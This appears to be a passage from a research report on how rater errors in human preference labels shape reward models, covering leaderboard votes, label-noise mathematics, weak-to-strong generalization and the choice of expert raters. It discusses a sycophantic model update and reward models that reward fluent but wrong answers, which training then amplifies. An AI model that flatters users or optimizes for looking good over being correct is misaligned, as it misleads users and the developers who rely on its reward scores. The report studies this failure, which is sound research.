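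The testers' unease is limited evidence that they recognized the flaw. Sycophancy was a known risk, but none of them explicitly flagged it, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers felt that something was off, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. Both the hits and the false alarms are needed to estimate how well testers can detect a flawed update. Users who liked the update may also have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it.

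The episode shows that many users can favourably rate a model that has a problem a few experienced people partly detect. OpenAI responded by committing to block launches over such qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests look good.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Arena, previously called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a public ranking. AI companies want to rank highly, so they have a reason to learn what voters like.

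In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard, but it was not the version Meta had released to the public. The leaderboard's operators said, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Surge AI, which sells expert labelling, says that when someone asked this version what time it was, it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but never answered the question.

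Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. In the other, they preferred an answer that misplaced one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz*. The company attributes such results to voters who skim for two seconds and reward length, formatting and confidence.

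The 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret because Surge AI doesn't say who reviewed the votes, how it selected them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, or how many disagreements were about facts and how many about taste. If voters had chosen between the two answers at random, the reviewers would have disagreed with about half of the votes. The figure therefore suggests that these votes had little to do with the reviewers' idea of quality, but it doesn't show that voters consistently prefer worse answers. It would help to know how often two of the company's own reviewers disagree. Surge AI also stands to gain commercially if developers stop relying on free votes and pay for experts.

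Arena defends its voters by saying that they are unpaid and so vote out of interest, that they judge answers to their own prompts, and that they include subject-matter experts whom labelling firms could not hire. People know best what they wanted from a prompt, but they often ask factual questions because they don't know the answer, which makes them poorly placed to spot a false one.

The leaderboard's operators have also tried to measure the effect of style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style features to the Bradley–Terry model, so that it accounts for both which models are competing and how their answers look. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore scores only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. They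 then estimated how much each feature sways votes and ranked the models as if their answers had been alike in style.

Length had a much larger effect than the counts of headings, bold text and lists. After the adjustment, the smaller models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

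Li and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment can remove real quality along with style. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step will be longer and may also be better. Adjusting for style also cannot correct for errors that voters never noticed. In a post introducing a separate ranking that combines votes with fact-checking, Arena accepts that checking claims is slow and that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy.

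Companies can also tune a model to voters' tastes by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies did this privately. Arena replied that the benefit is small, about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, or a 51.6% chance of winning an otherwise even match, and that it disappears as new votes come in. That is a good answer if a version won by luck, but if voters preferred its formatting, new voters probably will too. Arena also argued that any large gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model, which is hard to reconcile with its own finding that length alone can move the rankings.

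### Ties on trust, but a clear winner

A much larger project, HUMAINE, asked people to judge several qualities separately. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow of Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two unnamed models at once. Participants picked their own topics and sent both models the same messages, at least three per conversation. They then chose a winner or a tie on each of five questions.

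| What participants compared | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
| Task performance and reasoning | 32% (ages 18–34) to 39% (55 and over) |
| Communication style | 17–20%, depending on age |
| Overall winner | 10% |

In total, 65% of comparisons were ties on trust but only 10% were ties overall, so in at least 55% the participant chose an overall winner without considering it more trustworthy than the loser. The same subtraction within the youngest and oldest age groups shows that at least a fifth of their comparisons had an overall winner but a tie on task performance. Something other than task performance must have decided those comparisons, and people saw differences most readily in style.

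Cue substitution would produce this pattern, but the ties may also have been correct. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similar in safety, or that ordinary conversations rarely test it. Most of the conversations were requests for information, and if two models both give a sensible recipe, a rater has little basis for comparing their ethics. It is also reasonable to prefer the model that writes better when both do a task equally well.

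The ties are more worrying where one model made a mistake that the participant missed. Petrova and colleagues cite Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, who found that human feedback underweights factual errors and is biased by an assertive tone. HUMAINE didn't measure how many errors the tied conversations contained. An experiment could plant a known error in one model's replies, then check whether participants still rated the two models equally trustworthy and whether the error changed their choice of winner.

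## What rater error does to a reward model

A rater who prefers the fluent answer about confidence intervals to the correct one adds a wrong label to the dataset. The effect of many such labels depends on whether they favor the same kind of answer. Random errors fall in both directions, so they make a reward model's scores less precise, and a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. If raters share an error, the reward model learns a wrong preference, and more labels reinforce it.

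### Labels that flip at random

Suppose that raters who made no mistakes would choose output A over output B with probability p. Suppose also that each label flips with probability ε for reasons unrelated to the outputs, such as a lapse of attention. A label then favours A if the rater preferred A and the label didn't flip, or if the rater preferred B and it did:

observed share for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

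*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for ranking items from crowd workers' comparisons. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the flips do:

observed share − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

If ε is below one half, the observed share stays on the same side of 50%, so the better output still gets the higher score. But the share's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which narrows the gap between the two scores. If p is 90% and a fifth of labels flip, 74% of labels favour A, and the gap falls from about 2.2 points to about 1.05.

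Smaller margins take more labels to detect. A study needs about 2.63/δ² independent judgements to have a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% significance level, where δ is how far the true preference share is from 50%, according to a standard approximation given in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026). If one output is definitely better and raters pick it with accuracy a, then δ is a − 1/2, and the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(2a − 1)².

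By this formula, raters who are 90% accurate need about 16 labels, and raters who are 60% accurate need about 263, or 16 times as many. The approximation is rough at high accuracy and probably understates the difference. The less accurate raters would save money only if each of their labels cost less than a sixteenth as much. The labels need not all come from the same pair, because a reward model can combine evidence from many pairs that contain the same flaw.

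Lee studies comparisons between whole models, where small margins are common. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena, six had margins of 0.10 or less, and a typical pair among those six would need about 500 judgements to tell the models apart. If one model wins 56% of the time, about 730 would be needed. If a fifth of those votes had been flipped at random, the win rate without the flips would be 60%, and about 263 judgements would be enough. Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often means there were too few judgements, and doesn't show that the models are equally good.

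Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels fit this account. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on altered versions of HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. Accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels grew. It fell least on safety comparisons, probably because preferences there are clearer, and a large margin can shrink a lot before it disappears. Ordinary raters favor the better output by a smaller margin when the flaw is subtle, so random error should hide subtle flaws first.

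### Pooling raters who lean the same way

Developers often give the same pair of outputs to several raters and take a majority vote. If 25 raters err independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 31% of the time. Voting therefore amplifies any tendency the raters share, including a tendency to choose the worse output.

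| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 7 independent raters | Majority of 25 independent raters |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 85% |
| 45% | 39% | 31% |
| 31% | 14% | 2% |

The last row describes the rater from an earlier section who had a d′ of 0.3 and a push of 1 towards fluent answers. A developer who asked 25 such raters about the confidence interval would almost certainly get the wrong label, and the raters would probably agree strongly on it.

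Raters are rarely independent, because they read the same instructions and find the same passages hard. According to Lee, if any two judgements have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n judgements is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, 25 raters are equivalent to about seven independent ones, so the middle column of the table is the better guide. Adding more raters with that correlation can never make the group equivalent to more than ten independent ones. Dependence makes pooling less useful when raters are mostly right and less harmful when they are mostly wrong.

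An average accuracy figure can hide errors that raters share. If raters are right 80% of the time on half the pairs and 40% of the time on the other half, where the flaws are subtle, their overall accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of 25 such raters gets nearly all of the first half right but only about 15% of the second, for an overall accuracy of about 58%. The developer would have paid for 25 times as many labels to get slightly worse accuracy than a single rater's, and nearly all the remaining mistakes would be on the pairs with subtle flaws.

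### When raters are better at some flaws than others

Random error can do more than blur the scores if raters make more mistakes about some qualities than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, describe the difficulty by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(A, B)(r_A − r_B)))

The number β measures how reliably a particular rater judges a particular pair. A rater whose β is zero is guessing, and one with a very high β nearly always picks the better output. The same person may have a high β on one pair and a low β on another. The learning algorithm isn't given these values, and standard RLHF treats all raters as equally reliable on all pairs.

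Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the effects of uneven rater reliability on two simulated control tasks, using four computer programs as raters, each reliable in a different part of the task. A simulated walker earned an average reward of 259 when the algorithm assigned comparisons to raters at random, and 890 when it sent each comparison to the most reliable rater. On a pole-balancing task, the average rose from 396 to 756, although results varied widely between runs. These gains show how much perfect knowledge of raters' expertise would help, but Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody has such knowledge of real people. Their simulated raters are also never more likely to choose the worse option than the better one, because β doesn't go below zero, so uneven reliability greatly reduced the rewards even without any shared error.

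Rater error can make a reward model penalize messy formatting more than factual errors. Suppose that, without mistakes, 95% of raters would choose a correct answer over one with a factual error, and 70% would choose a well-formatted answer over a messy one. The model's score gaps would be about 2.94 points for correctness and 0.85 for formatting. If 42% of labels flip when the answers differ in factual accuracy, but only 10% flip when they differ in formatting, the correct answer wins 57% of the time and the well-formatted one 66%. The gaps then become about 0.29 and 0.66.

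Raters still choose the better output more than half the time in both kinds of pair. But if the reward model adds these effects together, a wrong, well-formatted answer outscores a correct, messy one by 0.37 points. Including many pairs in which one answer is wrong and the other is messy would help correct this. If most pairs differ in only one way, the developer could measure above-chance accuracy on every type of pair and still train a model to give up factual accuracy for better formatting.

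Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied errors whose probability depends on features of what the rater is comparing. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels for simulated robots, using several methods to choose which ones. With 10% of labels flipped, feature-dependent errors did more damage than the same number of uniform errors in 83% of cases. The learning algorithm included RIME, a method that treats labels close to the reward model's own predictions as correct and can reverse labels far from them.

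RIME is risky when most raters share a mistake. If most raters favour the fluent answer, the reward model will soon predict that preference, and a statistician's correct label will look like an error. RIME might then reverse one of the few labels that could have counteracted the shared mistake.

However, some errors that depend on features are nearly harmless. Li, Kethireddy and Das also had a small vision-language model choose between images of a cart balancing a pole. It was wrong about 46% of the time, but the system trained on its choices did far better than one trained with the same share of uniform errors. Most of the wrong choices were between nearly identical images, so either choice was almost equally good. Raters who confuse two nearly identical answers will likewise do little harm, however low their accuracy. But systems trained on any of the vision-language models' choices failed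 on a soccer task.

Nobody in these experiments judged text. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says that errors in language preference data also tend to depend on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. It also says that reward models tend to memorise the mistaken patterns.

### How a surface cue becomes a reward

When raters use a surface cue in place of quality, they put some weight on the cue in every choice. Let q stand for an answer's quality and c for its fluency, with weights w_q and w_c. The Bradley–Terry model becomes:

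P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−[w_q(q_A − q_B) + w_c(c_A − c_B)]))

In the running example, let q be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be 1 for a fluent answer and 0 for a plain one. The rater with a d′ of 0.3 was right 31% of the time when the wrong answer was more fluent and 82% of the time when the correct answer was. Weights of about 0.36 for correctness and 1.16 for fluency reproduce both figures.

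The scores that best fit these raters' labels are 0.36q + 1.16c. The reward model therefore rewards fluency because the raters relied on it, and a larger dataset would only make the estimate of 1.16 more precise.

The language model is then trained to maximize this reward. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible result of training is the starting model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the output's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. The table shows the results for two different starting points with λ at 0.2.

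| Answer | Score | Start 1 | After training | Start 2 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fluent | 1.52 | 25% | 86% | 5% | 40% |
| Wrong and fluent | 1.16 | 25% | 14% | 45% | 59% |
| Correct and plain | 0.36 | 25% | 0.3% | 45% | 1% |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 25% | under 0.1% | 5% | under 0.1% |

From the first starting point, training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 86%, even though fluency counts for about three times as much as correctness. The model can already write answers that are both correct and fluent, and those score highest. At the second starting point, correct answers are usually plain and wrong ones usually fluent, as in the running example. Training from there lowers the share of correct answers from 50% to 41% and raises the share of fluent ones from 50% to 99%. If raters had given fluency no weight, the share of correct answers would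 have risen to 86% from either starting point.

The average reward still rises from 0.76 to about 1.3 in the second case, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. Human evaluators can be fooled too. In the 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

Tests of finished reward models suggest that many have learned to reward style. The benchmark RM-Bench pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and varies their style. The correct answer has the more attractive style in "easy" pairs, and the incorrect one does in "hard" pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) lists results for nine earlier reward models, four of which scored below 50% on the hard pairs. One of these four was right on 88.9% of easy pairs and 42.1% of hard ones. If we treat it as a rater in the earlier formula,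 it has a d′ of about 0.7 and a push of about 1 towards the attractive style. The test can't show where that push came from, because the labels in public datasets come from language models as well as people.

A 2024 workshop proposal, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, says that reward models often give too much weight to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness, and it attributes much of this to unreliable human feedback. It proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model according to how well a rater's feedback can be expected to match their real preferences, given what they know and can judge. If someone who has never studied statistics chose between two answers about confidence intervals, their choice would then count as weaker evidence of which answer is correct.

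In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjustment produced preference models that gave more weight to factuality. The adjustment requires a good estimate of what each rater can judge. The next section covers methods that estimate reliability from the labels themselves, such as the one in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. The dataset also has to contain some labels from people who can see the flaw, because discounting everyone else's labels doesn't supply the missing information.

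### More labels or better ones

When Liu, Zeng and colleagues built the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, they found that a reward model did not improve as its dataset grew if the labels were poor. It should have improved if the main problem were random error. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking. Human annotators verified a small set, language models labelled more pairs using similar verified examples as a guide, and reward models helped to filter the rest.

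In an experiment with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. But about 290,000 pairs from the curated training set, or 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. Scores kept rising as the researchers added curated pairs, so more data did help when the labels were good.

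They also reversed the labels on pairs they had discarded, and training on these pairs improved the scores further. Reversing random labels would only produce more random labels, so the discarded labels must have been wrong more often than right. However, the researchers had discarded those pairs because their labels conflicted with other labels or with models' predictions, so the result is weak evidence of how common such errors were in the original data.

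Another experiment varied the information and tools available to human annotators. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 points across benchmarks. Adding pairs that annotators had judged from the conversation and the two responses alone raised this by 0.4 points. Giving annotators a description of what a good response needed, with guidelines for that example, raised it by 1.1. The full procedure, which let annotators use search engines and AI assistants and required them to check facts and have code run, raised it by 3.2. The same annotators worked under all three conditions but judged different sets of pairs. The researchers had checked beforehand that the choice of pairs made at most 0.6 points of difference, so it could explain the gain of 0.4 but not the gain of 3.2.

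Filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human curation. These results support spending on better labels before spending on more labels. They don't show that better labels require specialists, because the experiment changed the annotators' tools and instructions and didn't compare experts with lay raters.

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision with small language models and with people who had little time. The resulting comparisons worked better when used to improve the example answers a model learns from than when used to train the model directly.

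### Models that outperform their labellers

The strongest objection is that a capable model may not copy its raters' mistakes. A large language model has already been trained on statistics textbooks, so it may need labels only to learn which qualities the developer wants, out of those it can recognise. If the labels are right somewhat more often than wrong, and the mistakes follow no pattern, "prefer correct answers" may fit them better than any other simple rule. The reward model could then be more accurate than its raters.

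In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea with a small model in place of the human raters. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

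PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels scores 90%, the PGR is 0.5. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels.

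Results were much worse for reward models trained on ChatGPT preference data, the task closest to this report's subject. OpenAI says in its summary of the work that the confidence method "still doesn't work" on that data. When EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested proposed improvements, only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of helping consistently.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theory of how a strong reward model can draw on knowledge from its pre-training. The theory assumes the strong model has already learned which features matter for the task. This assumption is reasonable for confidence intervals but more doubtful for a new research question.

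More recent results are mixed. Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. With the basic method, the larger models came within about 1 percentage point of the ceiling on new examples from the same dataset, but fell 6.4 points short on other datasets. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those points to the weak labels, because reward models trained on the original labels also transferred poorly. A method that keeps the model's internal representations close to their starting point cut the part due to weak labels to 0.23 points.

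This is encouraging evidence about the mistakes a small model adds to a dataset, but the experiment's "gold" labels were the datasets' own preference labels. If the people who supplied those labels shared a preference for fluent errors, a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned that preference too.

The largest reported improvement came from a team of nine Claude agents that looked for better methods, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026). Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also beat the human-tuned ones on mathematics and coding.

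The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see how each one scored against the correct labels. A developer who relies on raters because nobody else can judge the outputs doesn't have such scores. Another of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates how the labeller's error rate depends on features of each example. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, it improved results by only 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge and don't regard the result as a fundamental limit.

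### Why shared error is harder to learn past

A strong model can ignore mistakes that fit no pattern it can easily represent. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) formalizes this for a simple class of learners, in which a student inherits the part of its supervisors' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have the same average error in two situations, but the student's error is twice as large in one as in the other. A supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict how much harm its mistakes will do.

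Large language models can easily represent length, fluency and a confident tone, so reward models built on them are likely to inherit rater errors that follow these cues. A model trained on enough text to learn what a confidence interval means has also learned what people commonly think it means. If most raters choose a fluent answer that repeats the misconception, the misconception predicts their labels better than the correct definition does. A more capable model might then be better at predicting the raters' mistake. Training the model to favour its own initial predictions over the raters' labels could help, but only if those predictions reflect correctness and not what people tend to say.

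Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied cues that usually but not always go with the right answer. In their example, a classifier must tell cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. In their theory, if exceptions such as a cow in a desert are equally common in the supervisor's training data and the student's, the student always outperforms its supervisor, given enough labels. If exceptions are more common in one than in the other, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the benefit tends to shrink as the mismatch grows.

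A teacher who rates model outputs could be in this position, because clear prose that hides a misunderstanding may be much rarer in students' work than in a language model's. Liu, Dong and Lei found that retraining the student model on the examples where it was most confident helped considerably in image tests. Such retraining might not help with a cue that nearly every rater follows, because the student model could be most confident where the cue is strongest.

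A developer also can't always find a shared error by comparing raters with each other. Li and Cai show that disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ, but not the error they have in common. They construct two situations in which each supervisor gives the same labels but the correct answers differ. The student should rely more on one supervisor in the first situation and on the other in the second, but a developer can't determine which situation they are in from unlabelled data, however much they have.

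A developer can use trustworthy labels to choose between supervisors and to detect when a pool of raters leans toward wrong answers. In Li and Cai's setting, the number of labels needed to choose between supervisors depends mainly on how many supervisors there are, not on how complex the student is. Detecting a lean can also take few labels. If raters choose the correct answer only 31% of the time on a certain kind of pair, Lee's formula implies that about 73 such pairs with known answers would usually be enough to reveal the lean. If they choose it 45% of the time, the developer would need about 1,050.

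## Who counts as an expert, and how raters are chosen

A developer can use trustworthy labels to check whether a pool of raters leans towards wrong answers, but first has to find people who can supply those labels. Degrees and job titles are a starting point, but they don't guarantee that someone understands the subject. In Hoekstra and colleagues' survey, researchers misinterpreted confidence intervals in the same way as first-year students, so paying more to have those researchers judge answers on the topic would not have avoided the mistake.

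### Credentials, reputation and performance

People call someone an expert because of their credentials, their reputation, or their performance on the task. A credential, such as a degree or ten years in a job, shows that a person had the chance to learn, and a reputation shows that colleagues think they did. Performance shows whether the person can do the task, but to measure it a developer needs outputs whose quality is already known.

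Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, compared all three in the same people. They ran six workshops for 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their field. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed them as a group, and answered again.

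People with more experience generally had better reputations. The correlation between peers' ratings and years of experience ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and people rated themselves much as their peers did. But reputation had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any of the workshops, before or after the discussion.

Reputation may still predict accuracy slightly. The workshops had only 13 to 25 people each, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. The average of the six correlations, weighted by workshop size, is a little under 0.2 in the expected direction. By the formula for surface cues in an earlier section, always choosing the better-regarded of two such experts would yield the more accurate one about 56% of the time.

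Burgman and colleagues also note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do. A credential is therefore a reasonable first filter, but it does little to identify the best people among those who pass it. Estimating a quantity differs from comparing two model outputs, so even someone with a good record of estimates might not be a good rater.

### An index that needs no answer key

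Testing performance runs into a problem that *Performance-based assessment of expertise* describes: fields rely on experts because nobody else has the answers, so there is seldom a standard to test the experts against. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way around this, known as the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a person's scores vary between different items, and inconsistency is how much their scores vary when they score the same item again. A good judge should tell items apart and score each one consistently, so a high ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is a good sign.

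In a made-up example, three raters score three explanations of a confidence interval out of 10, then score them again a month later.

| Rater | Correct but plain | Partly correct | Wrong but fluent | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 9, 8 | 6, 5 | 2, 3 | 36 |
| Erratic rater | 8, 4 | 7, 3 | 3, 5 | 0.33 |
| Rater who goes by fluency | 2, 3 | 6, 5 | 9, 8 | 36 |

The statistician's average scores are 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5, which have a variance of 9. Multiplying this by the two ratings per explanation gives a discrimination of 18. The two scores for each explanation are one point apart, so their variance is 0.5. Dividing 18 by 0.5 gives 36. For the erratic rater, the same steps give 2 divided by 6, or about 0.33.

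The rater who judges by fluency gets the same index as the statistician, even though they rank the explanations in opposite orders. Like d′, the index compares separation with noise, but d′ also requires knowing which item is better. A program that scored answers by counting their words would give the same answer the same score every time, so its inconsistency would be zero and its index infinite.

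The index did moderately well when researchers tried it on tasks with known answers. Its ranking of 20 students doing mental arithmetic correlated a little under 0.5 with their accuracy, and its ranking of 12 experienced golfers putting at a mark correlated about 0.68. In both tests, though, everyone was aiming for the correct result and had no tempting alternative. Raters can be tempted to judge outputs by their fluency, which is easier to see than correctness.

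In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups did not differ significantly on the index, and scores were not related to flight experience. The geography students may have known enough about weather to rate it consistently without knowing how it affects a flight.

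A developer can therefore use the index to find raters who are unlikely to be good, but not to confirm that the rest are good. Repeating a few items in a rater's queue adds little work, but the repeats need to be far enough apart that the rater doesn't remember the earlier score.

### Experts who disagree

Qualified raters may still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes practising with the rating guide and discussing their differences.

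The main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The ICC is 1 if the responses differ and the psychiatrists always agree on the score for each one. It is 0 if scores depend only on who gave them, or on chance. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. Across the eight qualities, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly a response communicates an AI's limits) to 0.295 for active listening. Only about 9% of the variation in the boundaries scores reflected differences between the responses.

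Interviews helped explain the low figure. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a high score only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, and C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A scored 4 for boundaries.

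Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different but coherent clinical philosophies. This is convincing for boundaries but less certain for the other qualities, because each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know how consistent each one's ratings were. The paper also describes the harm scales in two opposite ways, as running from worst to best and as giving higher scores to more harmful responses, so it is unclear whether C, who gave the highest harm scores, was the strictest judge of harm or the most lenient.

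The ICC may also overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree about preference pairs. It counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but a strict rater and a lenient one can still choose the same output when they see two together. The ICC also falls when the outputs are all about equally good, because raters then have little difference in quality to agree on.

An expert's own standard can also change over time. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts gave to business proposals. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest changed by one point. The paper doesn't report how many scores this covers, and the percentages would fit as few as eight, so the figure is very rough. If it is close to the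 truth, it helps explain why the model's best imitation of any expert matched that person's scores only 46% of the time, since the expert might not have matched their own earlier scores more often.

Lin and colleagues also told the model which criteria each expert claimed to use. In one method, this lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. The experts may have been unable to put their real criteria into words, or may have described rules they came up with only after scoring. Either way, a developer who selects raters by asking how they judge outputs could be misled by a good answer.

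In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), people and language models labelled political texts by whether each contained a given concept, such as fiscal policy. Disagreement was concentrated on particular texts. The researchers recruited five specialists with doctorates, two for one topic and three for another. Each specialist labelled ten texts on which 13 language models had mostly agreed and ten on which the models had split. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave a text the same label.

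| Group | Texts the models agreed on | Texts the models split on |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

With only two possible labels, 60% is not far above the 50% expected from coin flips. The way the researchers picked the texts explains the models' figures but not the people's. With five specialists and 20 texts per topic, the exact percentages are uncertain, though the fall from 93% to 60% is large. Specialist knowledge apparently helped little on the contested texts. A developer who hired specialists to label those texts could expect the labels to be better informed, but not consistent.

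### Missing standards and rival standards

Experts may disagree because the instructions don't define what counts as good, or because the experts themselves hold different but defensible standards. A developer can fix the first problem by writing better instructions, but for the second has to decide whose standard the model should follow.

Nakamura and colleagues give an example of the first. Three doctoral students, who were also the study's authors, labelled texts about an adversary's domestic politics with an agreement of only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement on the same texts rose to 0.64. The students understood the new rules better than an outsider would because they had written them. However, most of the recent language models also came to agree with them more closely,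 so the written instructions must have accounted for some of the improvement.

Higher agreement doesn't prove that there was one right standard. If Jafari and colleagues had told the psychiatrists to give a high boundaries score only to responses with an explicit AI reminder, the scores would probably have converged, but A and C could still have disagreed about whether such reminders are good care. To find out why experts disagree, researchers can show each one the others' rules and ask whether they accept them. If an expert says "I hadn't thought of that", the instructions were probably incomplete. If the expert understands a rule and rejects it, the disagreement is about standards.

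Part of a dispute over standards may be factual. Expert B, the third psychiatrist, worried that a safe but cold response would make people close the chat and not try again. Researchers could test that by following what users do next. The answer might bring the psychiatrists closer together, although they could still differ on how to weigh a small risk to many people against a large risk to a few. Two experts who contradict each other on a purely factual question, such as what a 95% confidence interval means under its standard definition, can't both be right, however coherent their reasons are.

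Averaging hides these differences between experts. If A gives a response 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3, a score neither would defend. Preference pairs have the same problem. When half of the experts firmly choose one output and half firmly choose the other, the score gap that best fits the labels is zero, the same as if none of them could tell the outputs apart. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping the labels from each approach separate, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour by the model. This costs more and requires the developer to decide how to handle the disagreement, but developers who average the labels also make that decision, without considering it.

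### Qualification tests and hidden questions

The most direct way to choose raters is to test them on pairs where the better output is known. A developer might give applicants 20 such pairs and accept anyone who gets at least 16 right. An applicant who is right 90% of the time would have about a 96% chance of passing, compared with about 5% for one who is right 60% of the time and less than 1% for one who guesses.

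The results also depend on who applies. If only one applicant in ten is 90% accurate and the rest are 60% accurate, about a third of those who pass will be from the weaker group. A longer test would help, as would a second test for those who pass the first.

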